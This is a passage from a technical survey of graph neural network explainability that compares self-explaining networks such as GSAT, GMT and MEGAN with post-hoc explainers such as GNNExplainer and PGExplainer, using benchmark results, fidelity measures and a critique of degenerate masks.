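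This criticism applies most directly to networks that train on soft masks throughout. GSAT avoids part of the problem by sampling during training, but it draws one sample per step, and the sampled weights are still fractions unless the temperature is low.

### Counterfactual fidelity

To measure the consequences, Chen and colleagues introduced counterfactual fidelity, which is how strongly a network's predictions respond to changes in the highlighted subgraph. A network has (δ, ε)-counterfactual fidelity if, for every pair of graphs whose true label distributions differ by at least δ, its predictions differ by at least εδ. Both differences are total variation distances, calculated as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities.

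They also prove that a network whose predictions are always within η of the true distribution has a fidelity of at least 1 − 2η/δ. With η = 0.05 and δ = 0.5, for example, its predictions must differ by at least 0.4. But the proof uses only the triangle inequality and doesn't involve masks or sampling, so an accurate black-box network would also satisfy the theorem.

Checking every pair of graphs is impossible, so the practical estimate uses random masks:

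1. Take the extractor's raw edge scores, before the sigmoid, and compute their mean and standard deviation.
2. Draw new raw scores from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and apply the sigmoid.
3. Run the predictor with the random mask and measure how far its prediction moves.
4. Repeat this several times and average the distances.

On BA-2Motifs and MUTAG, GSAT's counterfactual fidelity was two to three times lower than that of predictions averaged over 10 or 100 sampled subgraphs. With other distance measures, it was up to about ten times lower. Using 100 samples was not consistently better than using 10.

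These numbers don't isolate the effect of averaging, because the averages came from a separately trained network, the sampled version of GMT described below. The estimate also depends on how spread out the scores are. If a network gives every edge a score close to 0.7, the random masks will be nearly identical to the real one and the prediction will hardly change.

### GMT-lin: weights in one round only

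Chen and colleagues' own network, the graph multilinear net (GMT), has two versions. GMT-lin is GSAT except that the edge scores weight the messages in only one round of message passing, and the other rounds use the plain graph. In their experiments, weighting the first round worked better than weighting the last, or weighting one round at a time and averaging the outputs.

This fixes the two-node example, since the message is multiplied by 0.5 on the way out and by 1 on the way back. But it introduces a new error in 2-nitropropane, where the oxygen's message now reaches the central carbon at half strength, although both bonds are kept in only 35% of draws. GMT-lin also makes the mask constrain the predictor less, because an edge with a score of 0 blocks messages only in the first round.

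### GMT-sam: averaging over samples

GMT-sam approximates the average directly by drawing multiple hard subgraphs for each training graph, running the predictor on each and averaging the outputs. In the two-node example, the typical error of this average is 0.16 with 10 draws and 0.05 with 100. Gradients reach the extractor through Gumbel-softmax noise and a straight-through estimator, which computes the output from the hard 0 or 1 but the gradient from the soft score.

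The published algorithm samples edges only approximately according to their scores, because it randomises twice. It adds the noise to an edge's score, then keeps the edge with a probability set by the noisy result. At a temperature of 1, an edge with a score of 0.9 would be kept in about 82% of draws rather than 90%. The discrepancy shrinks at lower temperatures.

More samples can also make training harder. GSAT's KL term, which GMT keeps, is zero if every edge has the default score r, and Chen and colleagues found that GMT-sam is more likely to reach this uninformative solution as the number of samples grows. A likely reason is that averaging predictions over samples reduces the loss from randomly dropping useful edges. Suppose the predictor gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 when a certain motif edge is included and 0.1 when it isn't, and the edge's score is 0.7. With one draw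 per step, the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303 = 0.76. With many draws, the averaged probability is 0.66 and the loss is 0.42. Raising the score to 1 lowers either loss to 0.11, so averaging cuts the incentive to raise it by more than half.

Where this happened, the team started training with one sample per graph, a stronger penalty and a default score of 1. BA-2Motifs and MNIST-75sp needed these settings with GIN, as did one particle-physics dataset.

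The extra passes through the predictor make training slower. With GIN and 100 samples, an epoch took 6.3 seconds on BA-2Motifs, compared with 0.7 for GSAT, and 137 seconds on MNIST-75sp, compared with 41. GMT-lin took about as long as GSAT.

### A second stage that returns to weights

Sampling 100 subgraphs for every prediction would take a lot of computation, so GMT-sam has a second training stage. This stage freezes the extractor, drops the sampling and trains a new predictor that needs only one pass per graph. In its basic form, this predictor runs on the graph weighted by the scores, a shortcut that Chen and colleagues criticise on theoretical grounds. They argue that it is harmless once the extractor has found the right subgraph, because the predictor then only has to learn how that subgraph relates to the label.

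They tried several ways of feeding the frozen mask to the new predictor. Their accuracies on Spurious-Motif show which part of the procedure matters:

| Predictor (GIN) | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 47.5% | 43.6% | 45.4% |
| GMT-sam after the first stage | 46.9% | 48.8% | 46.8% |
| GMT-sam, retrained on the weighted graph | 47.7% | 44.1% | 40.7% |
| GMT-sam, retrained with the lowest scores set to 0 | 60.1% | 54.3% | 55.8% |

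Neither averaging nor retraining on the weighted graph gave a consistent gain over GSAT. The large improvement came from removing the lowest-scoring edges. This is consistent with GMT-sam's masks identifying irrelevant edges well, but it is weak evidence that averaging over subgraphs improves predictions. The choice among these options also relied on validation accuracy, and the validation graphs in Spurious-Motif lack the spurious correlation.

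### Results on 12 benchmarks

Chen and colleagues tested GMT on 12 benchmarks, counting the three bias levels of Spurious-Motif separately. Four of these benchmarks consist of points in space, such as particle detections or the amino acids of a protein. The researchers report gains of up to 10% over the best earlier methods in both explanation quality and prediction. The following results are for GIN.

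| Dataset | Measure | GSAT | GMT-lin | GMT-sam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-75sp | Explanation AUC | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| | Accuracy | 96.2% | 96.0% | 96.5% |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.5 | Explanation AUC | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| | Accuracy | 47.5% | 47.7% | 60.1% |
| Spurious-Motif, b = 0.9 | Explanation AUC | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| | Accuracy | 45.4% | 46.2% | 55.8% |

GSAT with GIN already had an explanation AUC of 0.99 on both BA-2Motifs and MUTAG, which left little room for improvement. On MolHIV and Graph-SST2, GMT-sam scored higher than GSAT by about a point or less.

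The GSAT figures come from a rerun and are lower than those Miao and colleagues published in their main comparison on Spurious-Motif. They reported an explanation AUC of 0.78 at b = 0.5 and 0.72 at b = 0.9. Against the published figures, GMT-sam's advantage in explanation AUC falls from 0.11 to 0.07 at b = 0.5 and almost disappears at b = 0.9.

The theory doesn't fully explain GMT-lin's strong results, so closeness to the average can't be the only thing that determines a mask's quality. GMT-lin approximates the average more crudely than GMT-sam, yet its masks are clearly better at b = 0.9, and also better on three of the four datasets of points in space. On one of these, SynMol, its explanation AUC was 0.96, compared with 0.94 for GMT-sam and 0.89 for the best earlier method.

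### Later reruns

In *MetaGMT*, Bhattacharya, Shankar and colleagues (2025) adapted the official GMT code and got lower explanation AUCs over ten runs than the original paper reported. On Spurious-Motif, GMT-sam scored 0.74 at b = 0.5, down from 0.86, and GMT-lin scored 0.67 at b = 0.9, down from 0.81. GMT-sam's 0.74 is no better than GSAT's score in the original comparison. The standard deviations were also large, at 0.09 and 0.12. Differences in tuning may explain part of the drop, since a team proposing an improvement has little reason to tune its baseline hard. Still, the size of GMT's advantage on this dataset is uncertain.

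Bhattacharya and colleagues also warn that GMT's masks can still follow spurious correlations. To address this, they add an inner loop to training that adjusts a temporary copy of the predictor using the mask penalty on one node's neighbourhood, then tests the copy on the whole graph. The resulting loss updates both the extractor and the original predictor. With this loop, GMT-lin's explanation AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.80 at b = 0.5. At b = 0.9 the gain was only 0.03, well within the variation between runs.

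### Why a small gap does not make a mask faithful

A mask can be meaningless even when the prediction from the weighted graph equals the average prediction over sampled subgraphs. If every score is 0 or 1, sampling always returns the same subgraph, so the two predictions are identical. Suppose every graph in a dataset contains one green node and one violet node, both unrelated to the label. The extractor could work out the label from the rest of the graph, then highlight the green node for one class and the violet node for the other, so the predictor would only need to check the colour.

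Azzolin and colleagues proved that GMT-lin, among other networks, can reach the best possible accuracy with masks of this kind. Counterfactual fidelity doesn't reliably detect these masks either, because a predictor that reads the label from the mask is sensitive to changes in the mask. In one of their tests, it rejected only about 5% of deliberately misleading masks. The sampled average describes how the predictor responds to the subgraphs it receives, but in this example the extractor has already made the decision.

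## Comparison with GNNExplainer, saliency and other post-hoc explainers

Post-hoc explainers avoid that failure because the model they explain was trained to predict from the whole graph, so it never learned to read the label from a mask. But the explainer is separate from the model and has to infer what the model did. The main methods do this in quite different ways, and some need a few hundred times as much computation per explanation as others.

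### Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM

Gradient saliency scores an edge or a node feature by how much a very small change in its value would change the output. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradients for every edge and feature. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) used this method as a baseline in *GNNExplainer* but considered it a poor fit for graphs, because an edge is either present or absent and the gradient may be very large only in a tiny interval between the two.

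Gradients also miss redundant evidence. Suppose a molecule has two nitro groups and the model's output is min(1, a + b), where a and b are the weights of the groups. If both weights are 1, lowering either one slightly doesn't change the output, so both gradients are 0 and saliency marks neither group. Integrated Gradients, the main gradient-based baseline in *B-cos GNNs* (2026), accumulates the gradient as the input grows from zero to its real value. Along that path, each group has a gradient of 1 until both weights reach 0.5 and a gradient of 0 afterwards, so each gets a score of 0.5. This takes one backward pass per step along the path.

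Grad-CAM began in image recognition, and *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) lists it among the methods that researchers have adapted to graphs. It scores nodes using their vectors from a late layer. The weight for each vector entry is the output's gradient with respect to that entry, averaged over all nodes. A node's score is the weighted sum of its entries.

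In the earlier example of 2-nitropropane, one round of message passing gave the nitrogen the vector (1, 1, 2), each oxygen (0, 1, 1), the central carbon (3, 1, 0) and each end carbon (2, 0, 0). Suppose the final layer multiplies the sum of these vectors by the weights (−0.5, 1, 0.5), giving an output of 2. Grad-CAM gives 1.5 to the nitrogen and to each oxygen, −0.5 to the central carbon and −1 to each end carbon. These scores add up to the output only because the readout is a sum and the final layer is linear. Many implementations set negative scores to 0, which discards the evidence against the prediction. Like a readout mask, Grad-CAM scores vectors that already contain information from neighbouring atoms.

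### GNNExplainer

GNNExplainer searches for a small subgraph G_S from which the frozen model makes the same prediction. Ying and colleagues state the goal as

maximise I(Y; G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S)

where Y is the model's prediction. The model doesn't change, so H(Y) is a constant, and the task is to find the subgraph that leaves the model least uncertain. Trying every subgraph is impossible, so GNNExplainer gives each edge an adjustable number, collects these numbers in a table M and minimises

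−log P(ŷ | A ⊙ sigmoid(M)) + 0.005 · (sum of the scores) + entropy penalty

Here ŷ is the predicted label, A is the adjacency matrix and ⊙ multiplies each edge by its score. The entropy penalty pushes scores towards 0 or 1. The published settings also include a penalty based on the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the links between nodes. Gradient descent adjusts M for 100 to 300 steps, and this is repeated for each new graph.

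The size penalty is small. A bond with a score of 1 adds 0.005 to the loss, so it is worth keeping if dropping it would lower the predicted label's probability from 0.900 to below about 0.895.

GNNExplainer's objective averages over random subgraphs, but its search runs the model on a single weighted graph instead. The argument for this approximation assumes that the model is convex. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks are not convex, but report that the search usually finds good masks anyway. Chen and colleagues criticise the same approximation in self-explaining networks.

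GNNExplainer can also learn a mask over feature types, shared by all nodes. It replaces a masked feature with a value drawn from the data instead of 0, so that a removed feature isn't confused with one whose real value is 0. For graph classification, the published procedure ends by discarding low-scoring edges and keeping only the largest connected piece. In a molecule with two separate nitro groups, that step would remove one of them.

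On four synthetic node-classification datasets, GNNExplainer's explanation accuracy was on average 17.1% higher than that of alternatives including gradients and averaged attention weights. In the published examples of mutagenic molecules, it identified carbon rings and the NO₂ and NH₂ groups, while the gradient and attention baselines both missed the rings.

### PGExplainer and GraphMask

PGExplainer, the method of Luo and colleagues, replaces the separate searches with one small network that learns to produce masks for many graphs. *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks* describes this network as an MLP that takes the frozen model's node vectors and outputs a number for each edge. During training, PGExplainer turns this number into an edge weight with the same Gumbel-softmax noise as GSAT. The loss compares the model's predictions on the masked and whole graphs and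 adds a size penalty. Once trained, the MLP explains a new graph in a single pass. *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) notes that PGExplainer is limited to scoring structure, whereas GNNExplainer also covers features, and that PGExplainer treats edges as independent of each other.

PGExplainer's mask network is almost the same as GSAT's extractor. The main differences are that GSAT also trains the predictor, and that it penalises information where PGExplainer penalises size. Comparing the two therefore comes close to testing whether freezing the predictor matters.

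GraphMask, from *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020), also trains a mask network on a frozen model, but it places a hard gate on every message. An edge can be open in one layer and closed in another, so the masks also show which paths the model uses. The paper applied GraphMask to two graph-based NLP models, one for question answering and one for semantic role labeling (identifying who did what in a sentence).

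Other methods query the model many times. SubgraphX searches a tree of pruned graphs for an important connected subgraph. PGM-Explainer perturbs the graph repeatedly and fits a Bayesian network to the results, which can show how the explained features depend on each other. Both methods require a lot of computation. According to *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), SubgraphX's search tree grows exponentially, so the method can't be used on large graphs.

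| Method | Object of the explanation | Work for each new graph | Training required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, Grad-CAM | One prediction of a finished model | One forward and one backward pass | None |
| GNNExplainer | One prediction of a finished model | 100–300 forward and backward passes | None, but a new search each time |
| PGExplainer, GraphMask | Predictions of a finished model, using patterns shared across graphs | One pass through the model and the mask network | A mask network; the model stays frozen |
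| SubgraphX, PGM-Explainer | One prediction of a finished model | Many forward passes | None, or a small substitute model |
| GSAT, MEGAN | The network's own prediction | Nothing beyond the prediction | The whole network |

Explaining the 4,337 molecules in the larger mutagenicity dataset would take between 434,000 and 1.3 million forward and backward passes with GNNExplainer and 4,337 with saliency.

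### The frozen-model argument

Miao and colleagues attribute the weakness of post-hoc explainers to the frozen model. Because it was trained only on whole graphs, it may score a good subgraph poorly, and the explainer can adjust only the mask. GSAT trains the extractor and predictor together, so the predictor can adapt to the masked graphs.

In their experiments on BA-2Motifs, GNNExplainer's loss stayed high and its masks were poor. On MUTAG, PGExplainer and GraphMask chose good subgraphs in the first 5 to 10 epochs, while their loss was still high, but further training lowered the loss and ruined the masks. The original papers recommend stopping after a few epochs, but someone without a known correct explanation can't tell when the masks are at their best. Results also depended heavily on which frozen model the explainer received, even though all the models were accurate (about 100% on BA-2Motifs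 and 90% on MUTAG).

Miao and colleagues interpret the MUTAG result as overfitting, with the mask networks finding features that separate the training labels but are irrelevant in general. Freezing the model could also partly explain the result. A lower loss means that the mask network found subgraphs to which the model responds strongly. Those responses are real, but the model would never receive such fragments in ordinary use.

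Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, identify a more mechanical problem. Multiplying messages by scores below 1 shrinks them, whatever they contain. Suppose the five bonds of 2-nitropropane carry messages of equal length, with the earlier scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. The average squared length then falls to (0.81 + 0.49 + 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.04)/5, or about a third of the original. The prediction may change because the signals are weaker, even if the mask has kept the right information. In later layers this shrinkage is likely but not certain, since removing one of two messages that cancel each other makes their sum larger. In the paper's experiments, the shrinkage persisted or grew with depth.

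To separate this effect from bad explanations, the team used the correct explanation as the mask. On Rings-Count, a benchmark about the rings in a molecule, the prediction still deteriorated by 0.57 on a normalised scale. Their remedy replaces the lost part of each message with noise:

√p · m + √(1 − p) · ε

Here m is the message, p is the edge's score and ε is a random vector with the same length as m. The expected squared length is the same for every p. With this change, the deterioration fell to 0.02, and the model needed no retraining.

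In the same test, however, the deterioration under noise was only 0.04 with random masks of the same size, so the prediction was little help in telling a correct explanation from an arbitrary one. On a second benchmark, Rings-Max, the random masks did slightly better than the correct ones (0.13 and 0.14). A search needs a model whose predictions hold up on good fragments and get worse on wrong ones.

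Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2023) propose a different fix in *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*. Several subgraphs can produce the same label for different reasons, so matching the label is too weak a requirement. They add a loss that also keeps the masked graph's internal vectors close to those of the original graph at every layer. One version compares the vectors directly, and the other compares their distances to about 20 anchors, the centres of clusters the model forms from other graphs. On the mutagenicity data, the anchor version raised PGExplainer's explanation AUC from 0.84 to 0.95 and GNNExplainer's from 0.75 to 0.79. Much of PGExplainer's weakness on this data therefore came from its objective and could be fixed without retraining the model.

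### Unstable and fragile masks

GNNExplainer starts each search from random scores, so two runs on the same graph and model can produce different explanations. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a review saying that *Sweet Home Alabama* won't win any Academy Awards but "will definitely win some hearts". The model correctly classified the review as positive. One run of GNNExplainer highlighted "definitely win some hearts", and another highlighted "win academy awards", which in context is the negative part of the sentence.

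To measure inconsistency between runs, researchers ran each explainer five times and counted the edges on which the masks disagreed. Among the top six edges in the mutagenicity data, the masks disagreed on an average of 4.8 for GNNExplainer and 3.4 for PGExplainer. Anchors reduced these figures to 4.0 and 1.9. Saliency and Grad-CAM have a practical advantage here because a backward pass through a fixed model gives the same result each time.

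Post-hoc masks can also change sharply after a small change to the graph. In *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) designed attacks that add or delete a few edges while keeping the prediction correct and the originally highlighted edges in the graph. Changing two edges could replace 70% of the highlighted edges. The attacker needed to know the explainer's loss and output, but not its internal details. Some of this sensitivity may come from the model, which could have used different evidence in the altered graph.

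### Explaining the model people use

The main reply to the frozen-model argument is that GSAT's mask explains GSAT, not the model already in use. If a company screens molecules with a trained network, a chemist who questions a result wants to know why that network gave it. *From Text to Graph* (2025) also distinguishes post-hoc methods, which use the frozen model's parameters, from self-interpretable methods, which modify the network. Fine-tuning the company's network with GSAT would produce a model closer to the original, but it would still have different weights and could give different answers.

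GSAT is designed to find the part of the graph that is informative about the true label, whereas a post-hoc explainer should find whatever the model relied on, even if the model was wrong to rely on it. If the model uses a shortcut, a good post-hoc mask will highlight the shortcut and get a low explanation AUC.

Zhao and colleagues built a dataset called MixMotif to test this. Like Spurious-Motif, it joins a motif that determines the label to one of three kinds of base. They trained one network on random pairings and another on data in which each motif tended to appear with a particular base. The biased network was 99.4% accurate on test graphs with the same tendency and 76.5% accurate on graphs without it, so it relied partly on the base. PGExplainer did not reveal this. Its AUC for the motif was 0.75 on the biased network and 0.71 on the unbiased one. With alignment, its AUC was 0.27 on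 the biased network and 0.80 on the unbiased one.

Zhao and colleagues treat the low figure as a success, but it may be too low. When the base is random, a network that ignored the motif would classify only about a third of the graphs correctly. A network that gets 76.5% right must still use the motif a good deal, so a faithful mask should highlight both the motif and the base.

Another check, described in the survey by Li and colleagues, does not require knowing the correct explanation. It compares an explainer's scores for a trained model with its scores for the same model with random weights. If the two sets of scores are similar, the explainer is insensitive to what the model learned.

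### GSAT against the post-hoc methods

Miao and colleagues compared explanation AUCs over 10 random seeds, using GIN as the underlying network. They trained a separate model for each run of a post-hoc explainer and did not select models for being easy to explain.

| Method | BA-2Motifs | MUTAG | MNIST-75sp | Spurious-Motif, b = 0.5 | Spurious-Motif, b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.674 | 0.620 | 0.590 | 0.626 | 0.589 |
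| PGExplainer | 0.846 | 0.609 | 0.693 | 0.695 | 0.723 |
| GraphMask | 0.925 | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.667 |
| IB-subgraph | 0.861 | 0.910 | 0.512 | 0.573 | 0.473 |
| DIR | 0.828 | 0.644 | 0.324 | 0.782 | 0.491 |
| GSAT, trained from scratch | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.834 | 0.785 | 0.720 |
| GSAT, fine-tuned | 0.974 | 0.978 | 0.837 | 0.856 | 0.836 |

GSAT has a very large lead on MUTAG, and its results there also vary much less between runs. The standard deviation was 0.005 for GSAT trained from scratch and 0.171 for PGExplainer. On Spurious-Motif at b = 0.9, however, PGExplainer matches GSAT trained from scratch.

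Self-explaining networks in general do much less well in the table. GraphMask beats both IB-subgraph and DIR on BA-2Motifs and MNIST-75sp, and all three post-hoc methods beat both of them at b = 0.9. IB-subgraph and DIR were also very unstable on some datasets: IB-subgraph had a standard deviation of 0.28 on BA-2Motifs, and DIR had one of 0.29 on MUTAG. Training the extractor and predictor together is evidently not enough to produce good masks.

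The Spurious-Motif columns are hard to interpret as a test of post-hoc methods. The plain GIN that Miao and colleagues trained was only 39% accurate at b = 0.9, so an explainer has to account for predictions that are mostly wrong, and the motif may not be the correct explanation for them. Fine-tuned GSAT has by far the best masks at b = 0.9, but it is only 40% accurate, compared with 44% for GSAT trained from scratch.

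Post-hoc scores also vary greatly between research teams. Zhao and colleagues got 0.84 with PGExplainer on the mutagenicity data, compared with 0.61 in this table, using a graph convolutional network instead of GIN. Miao and colleagues note that Luo and colleagues had also reported higher figures, and attribute the difference to how each team chose its pretrained models. GSAT's 0.996 is still the highest result here, but its advantage over a well-tuned post-hoc method is probably much smaller than the gap in the table.

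### RbMotifs

Teufel and colleagues designed a regression test for MEGAN, the network with separate masks for evidence that raises and lowers a prediction. The test's dataset, RbMotifs, contains 5,000 random graphs with coloured nodes. Each mainly red motif adds a fixed amount to a graph's value, each mainly blue motif subtracts a fixed amount, and a small random number is added to the total. The correct explanation for a graph's value is the set of these motifs it contains.

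The gradient and GNNExplainer baselines explained a three-layer GATv2 network. GNES, an earlier method, computes masks from gradients, as a post-hoc explainer would, but also trains the network so that these masks match reference explanations. Its original formula sets negative values to 0, which discards every motif that lowers the prediction, so the team also tested a corrected version that uses absolute values. They had to rewrite GNES for both versions because the published code handles only two-class problems and one graph at a time.

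The results are averages over 25 runs. R² measures prediction quality, and mask size is the share of the graph that the mask highlights.

| Method | R² | Node AUC | Edge AUC | Mask size | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.57 ± 0.14 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.78 ± 0.20 |
| GNES, original, supervised | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.50 ± 0.22 |
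| GNES, corrected, supervised | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.74 ± 0.13 |
| MEGAN, one channel | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 1.10 ± 3.03 |
| MEGAN, one channel, supervised | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.53 ± 0.17 |
| MEGAN, two channels, co-trained | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 2.06 ± 0.85* |
| MEGAN, two channels, supervised | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 2.11 ± 0.36* |

Among the methods trained without correct explanations, MEGAN produces the best masks. The difference is clearest for edges, where GNNExplainer's 0.52 is hardly better than random scoring. In graphs with opposing motifs, GNNExplainer and the other single-mask methods often highlighted only one side. The two-channel versions also had to put each motif in the right channel, and the co-trained one still scored 0.94 for nodes.

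Training on the correct explanations helped MEGAN much more than it helped GNES. Even with this training, the original GNES scored lower than plain gradients because of how it handled negative values.

The fidelity column does not support the same ranking. For the six single-channel rows, fidelity measures how much more the prediction changes when the highlighted part is removed than when a random part of the same size is. One-channel MEGAN has the highest average of these rows, but its standard deviation is almost three times that average. Over 25 runs, the uncertainty in the average is about 0.6, which is larger than MEGAN's lead of 0.32 over GNNExplainer. Supervised one-channel MEGAN has nearly perfect AUCs but the second-lowest fidelity, so matching the expected explanation did not make the highlighted parts matter more to the prediction.

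The starred values are on a different scale because they use Fidelity*, which switches off one channel at the readout and checks the direction of the change. Teufel and colleagues warn against comparing starred values with the others.

The baselines and MEGAN also explain different networks, which predict with different accuracy. A GATv2 network with an R² of 0.89 may have learned the motifs less well, in which case even a perfect explainer would score below 1.

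### Solubility

The same team compared MEGAN with GNNExplainer on AqSolDB, a collection of about 10,000 molecules with measured solubility in water. Over five runs, MEGAN and the GATv2 network that GNNExplainer explained both reached an R² of 0.93, matching the best published result the team cites. MEGAN's masks covered 22% of the molecule on average, compared with 34% for GNNExplainer's, but both figures varied widely between runs.

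The fidelity was 1.26 ± 0.90 for GNNExplainer and 2.50 ± 2.29 for MEGAN. These two numbers cannot be compared either, since MEGAN's is again Fidelity*. (The median of 7.15 for solubility mentioned earlier comes from a different set of runs.)

This dataset has no ground-truth explanations, so the remaining evidence is a set of example molecules. MEGAN's channel for lower solubility consistently highlighted large carbon structures, and its other channel mostly highlighted groups with nitrogen or oxygen, as chemistry would suggest. GNNExplainer's masks for the GATv2 network showed no clear pattern. Its search may have failed, or the network may have reached the same accuracy using more scattered evidence. Running GNNExplainer on the trained MEGAN network would help distinguish these possibilities.

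### Benchmarks from other groups

The GSAT and MEGAN teams each ran these tests themselves, choosing the datasets and tuning the competing methods. Independent comparisons exist mostly for post-hoc methods. The survey by Li and colleagues cites GraphFramEx and GraphXAI, two projects that measure explanation quality. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) adds chemical tasks with known explanations. These test whether an explainer recovers a structural rule, such as the presence of a certain ring. The paper describes this ability as a prerequisite for explaining more complex chemical properties.

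*NICE* uses molecular datasets from GraphXAI and B-XAIC. Its team had a stake in how well its own method did, but little in how the older methods rank against each other. All of them explained a GIN classifier.

| Dataset | Saliency | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | NICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Benzene | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Alkane carbonyl | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
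| Fluoride carbonyl | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Indole | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| PAINS | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Rings-Count | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Rings-Max | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

These AUCs are for masks that keep the top 30% of edges, so they are not directly comparable with those in GSAT's test. Plain saliency beats GNNExplainer on six of the eight datasets with a small fraction of the computation, but it is less dependable, doing worse than random scoring on two datasets. PGExplainer beats GNNExplainer on all eight. GNNExplainer is the usual baseline in papers on self-explaining networks, so beating it is weak evidence that these networks outperform post-hoc methods as a whole.

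Fidelity gives a different ranking. In *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested explainers on ten datasets with two kinds of network. Their score was the loss of confidence when the highlighted part is removed, minus the loss when only that part remains. Considering only Grad-CAM, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, Grad-CAM scored highest in 10 of the 20 combinations of dataset and network, GNNExplainer in 7 and PGExplainer in 3. On the protein dataset DD with GIN, Grad-CAM scored 70, GNNExplainer 30 and PGExplainer 25. On PROTEINS, another protein dataset, Grad-CAM scored −5, GNNExplainer 16 and PGExplainer 13.

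SeeExplainer, the paper's own method, scored highest in all 20 combinations. It divides the graph into connected pieces, measures the effect of removing each piece as a whole, and keeps those with an above-average effect. This captures cases where several edges matter more together than their separate effects suggest. The comparison is not quite even, however, because the other methods were held to five fixed mask sizes, while SeeExplainer appears to return one subgraph whose size it determines itself. A larger subgraph can improve both halves of the score.

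Neither of these 2026 comparisons includes a self-explaining network. *B-cos GNNs* is more useful for comparing such networks with post-hoc explainers. It retrains GSAT with the same kinds of underlying network as its other experiments, and compares it with GNNExplainer and Integrated Gradients applied to a conventional GIN. GSAT's extractor keeps its default settings, which may put it at some disadvantage against a new method tuned by its designers.

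Independent tests on regression tasks are even rarer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports that research on graph explanations focuses heavily on classification and that practitioners have no agreed standard for a good explanation. Support for MEGAN's advantage in separating positive from negative evidence therefore comes largely from its own developers' experiments.

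## Whether a mask shows what the model used

A high explanation AUC doesn't establish that the network based its prediction on the highlighted motif, even though the predictor g in f(G) = g(e(G)) receives only the masked graph. The extractor e computes the scores from the whole graph, so it can predict the label itself and pass it to g through its choice of what to highlight. Azzolin and colleagues call the result a degenerate explanation when the highlighted parts carry no information about the label.

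### Counting colours

The earlier example of a green node and a violet node comes from their synthetic dataset RBGV, whose graphs consist mainly of randomly connected red and blue nodes. A graph's label is 1 if it has more blue nodes than red ones, and 0 otherwise. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, neither of which has any edges. A self-explaining network can be perfectly accurate while highlighting only one of these two nodes:

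e(G) = the green node if red ≥ blue, or the violet node if blue > red

g(R) = 0 if R is the green node, 1 if R is the violet node, and an undecided 0.5 otherwise

The extractor does all the counting, and the predictor only decodes a colour. Someone reading the masks would conclude that green nodes lead to label 0 and violet nodes to label 1. Swapping green and violet in both formulas gives an equally accurate network with the opposite masks.

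### The theorem and its assumptions

The green and violet nodes form an anchor set, which is a set of nodes, one for each label, that all occur in every graph. Azzolin and colleagues proved a theorem for datasets with an anchor set. It makes three further assumptions:

- The graph determines its label, without noise.
- The extractor is hard, so every score is either 1 or a fixed default value.
- The mask highlights at least one node.

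Under these conditions, a network that highlights the anchor node for the correct label can reach the lowest possible expected loss, including any penalty on the mask. The theorem covers GSAT, LRI (a related method for points in space), CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN. The default score is 0 for CAL and SMGNN and r for the other three.

The proof covers each loss separately. In GSAT, each node with a score of 1 adds log(1/r) to the penalty, and nodes at r add nothing. The predictions are already perfect and the mask must highlight at least one node, so no allowed mask has a lower loss. SMGNN's size penalty leads to the same conclusion. In CAL, the remainder's vector can be zero, which lets all three terms of the loss reach their minimum.

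Penalties meant to make masks selective can therefore favour a code. At r = 0.7, highlighting a five-node house motif adds 5 × 0.36 = 1.8 to GSAT's penalty before weighting, but highlighting a single anchor node adds only 0.36. A second theorem extends the result to irrelevant subgraphs that needn't appear in every graph. Highlighting one that is no larger than the real explanation gives an equal or lower loss.

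Both theorems show that such solutions exist, but not that training will find them. For GSAT, the assumption of a non-empty mask also matters a good deal. A mask with every score at r has no penalty, and a predictor that uses the scores as weights could still count the colours in the uniformly weakened graph. That solution would have a lower loss than the green-and-violet code.

The theorem also treats the extractor as an arbitrary function, but a real extractor has to pass information about the answer to the node it highlights. In ordinary message passing, an isolated green node receives no messages, so its score would be the same in every graph. Azzolin and colleagues use ACR in their experiments, an architecture that lets information reach isolated nodes by adding a sum over all nodes to every node's update. An extractor with only local messages could use a node to encode the answer only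 if the evidence is within a few edges of that node, though in a small molecule every atom may be that close.

### What remains unknown about MEGAN

MEGAN is not among the five networks, and the experiments don't include it. The proof doesn't directly apply to MEGAN, because its co-training requires the scores in a channel to add up to a target. One node adds at most 1, so a single-node code would often fall short of that target.

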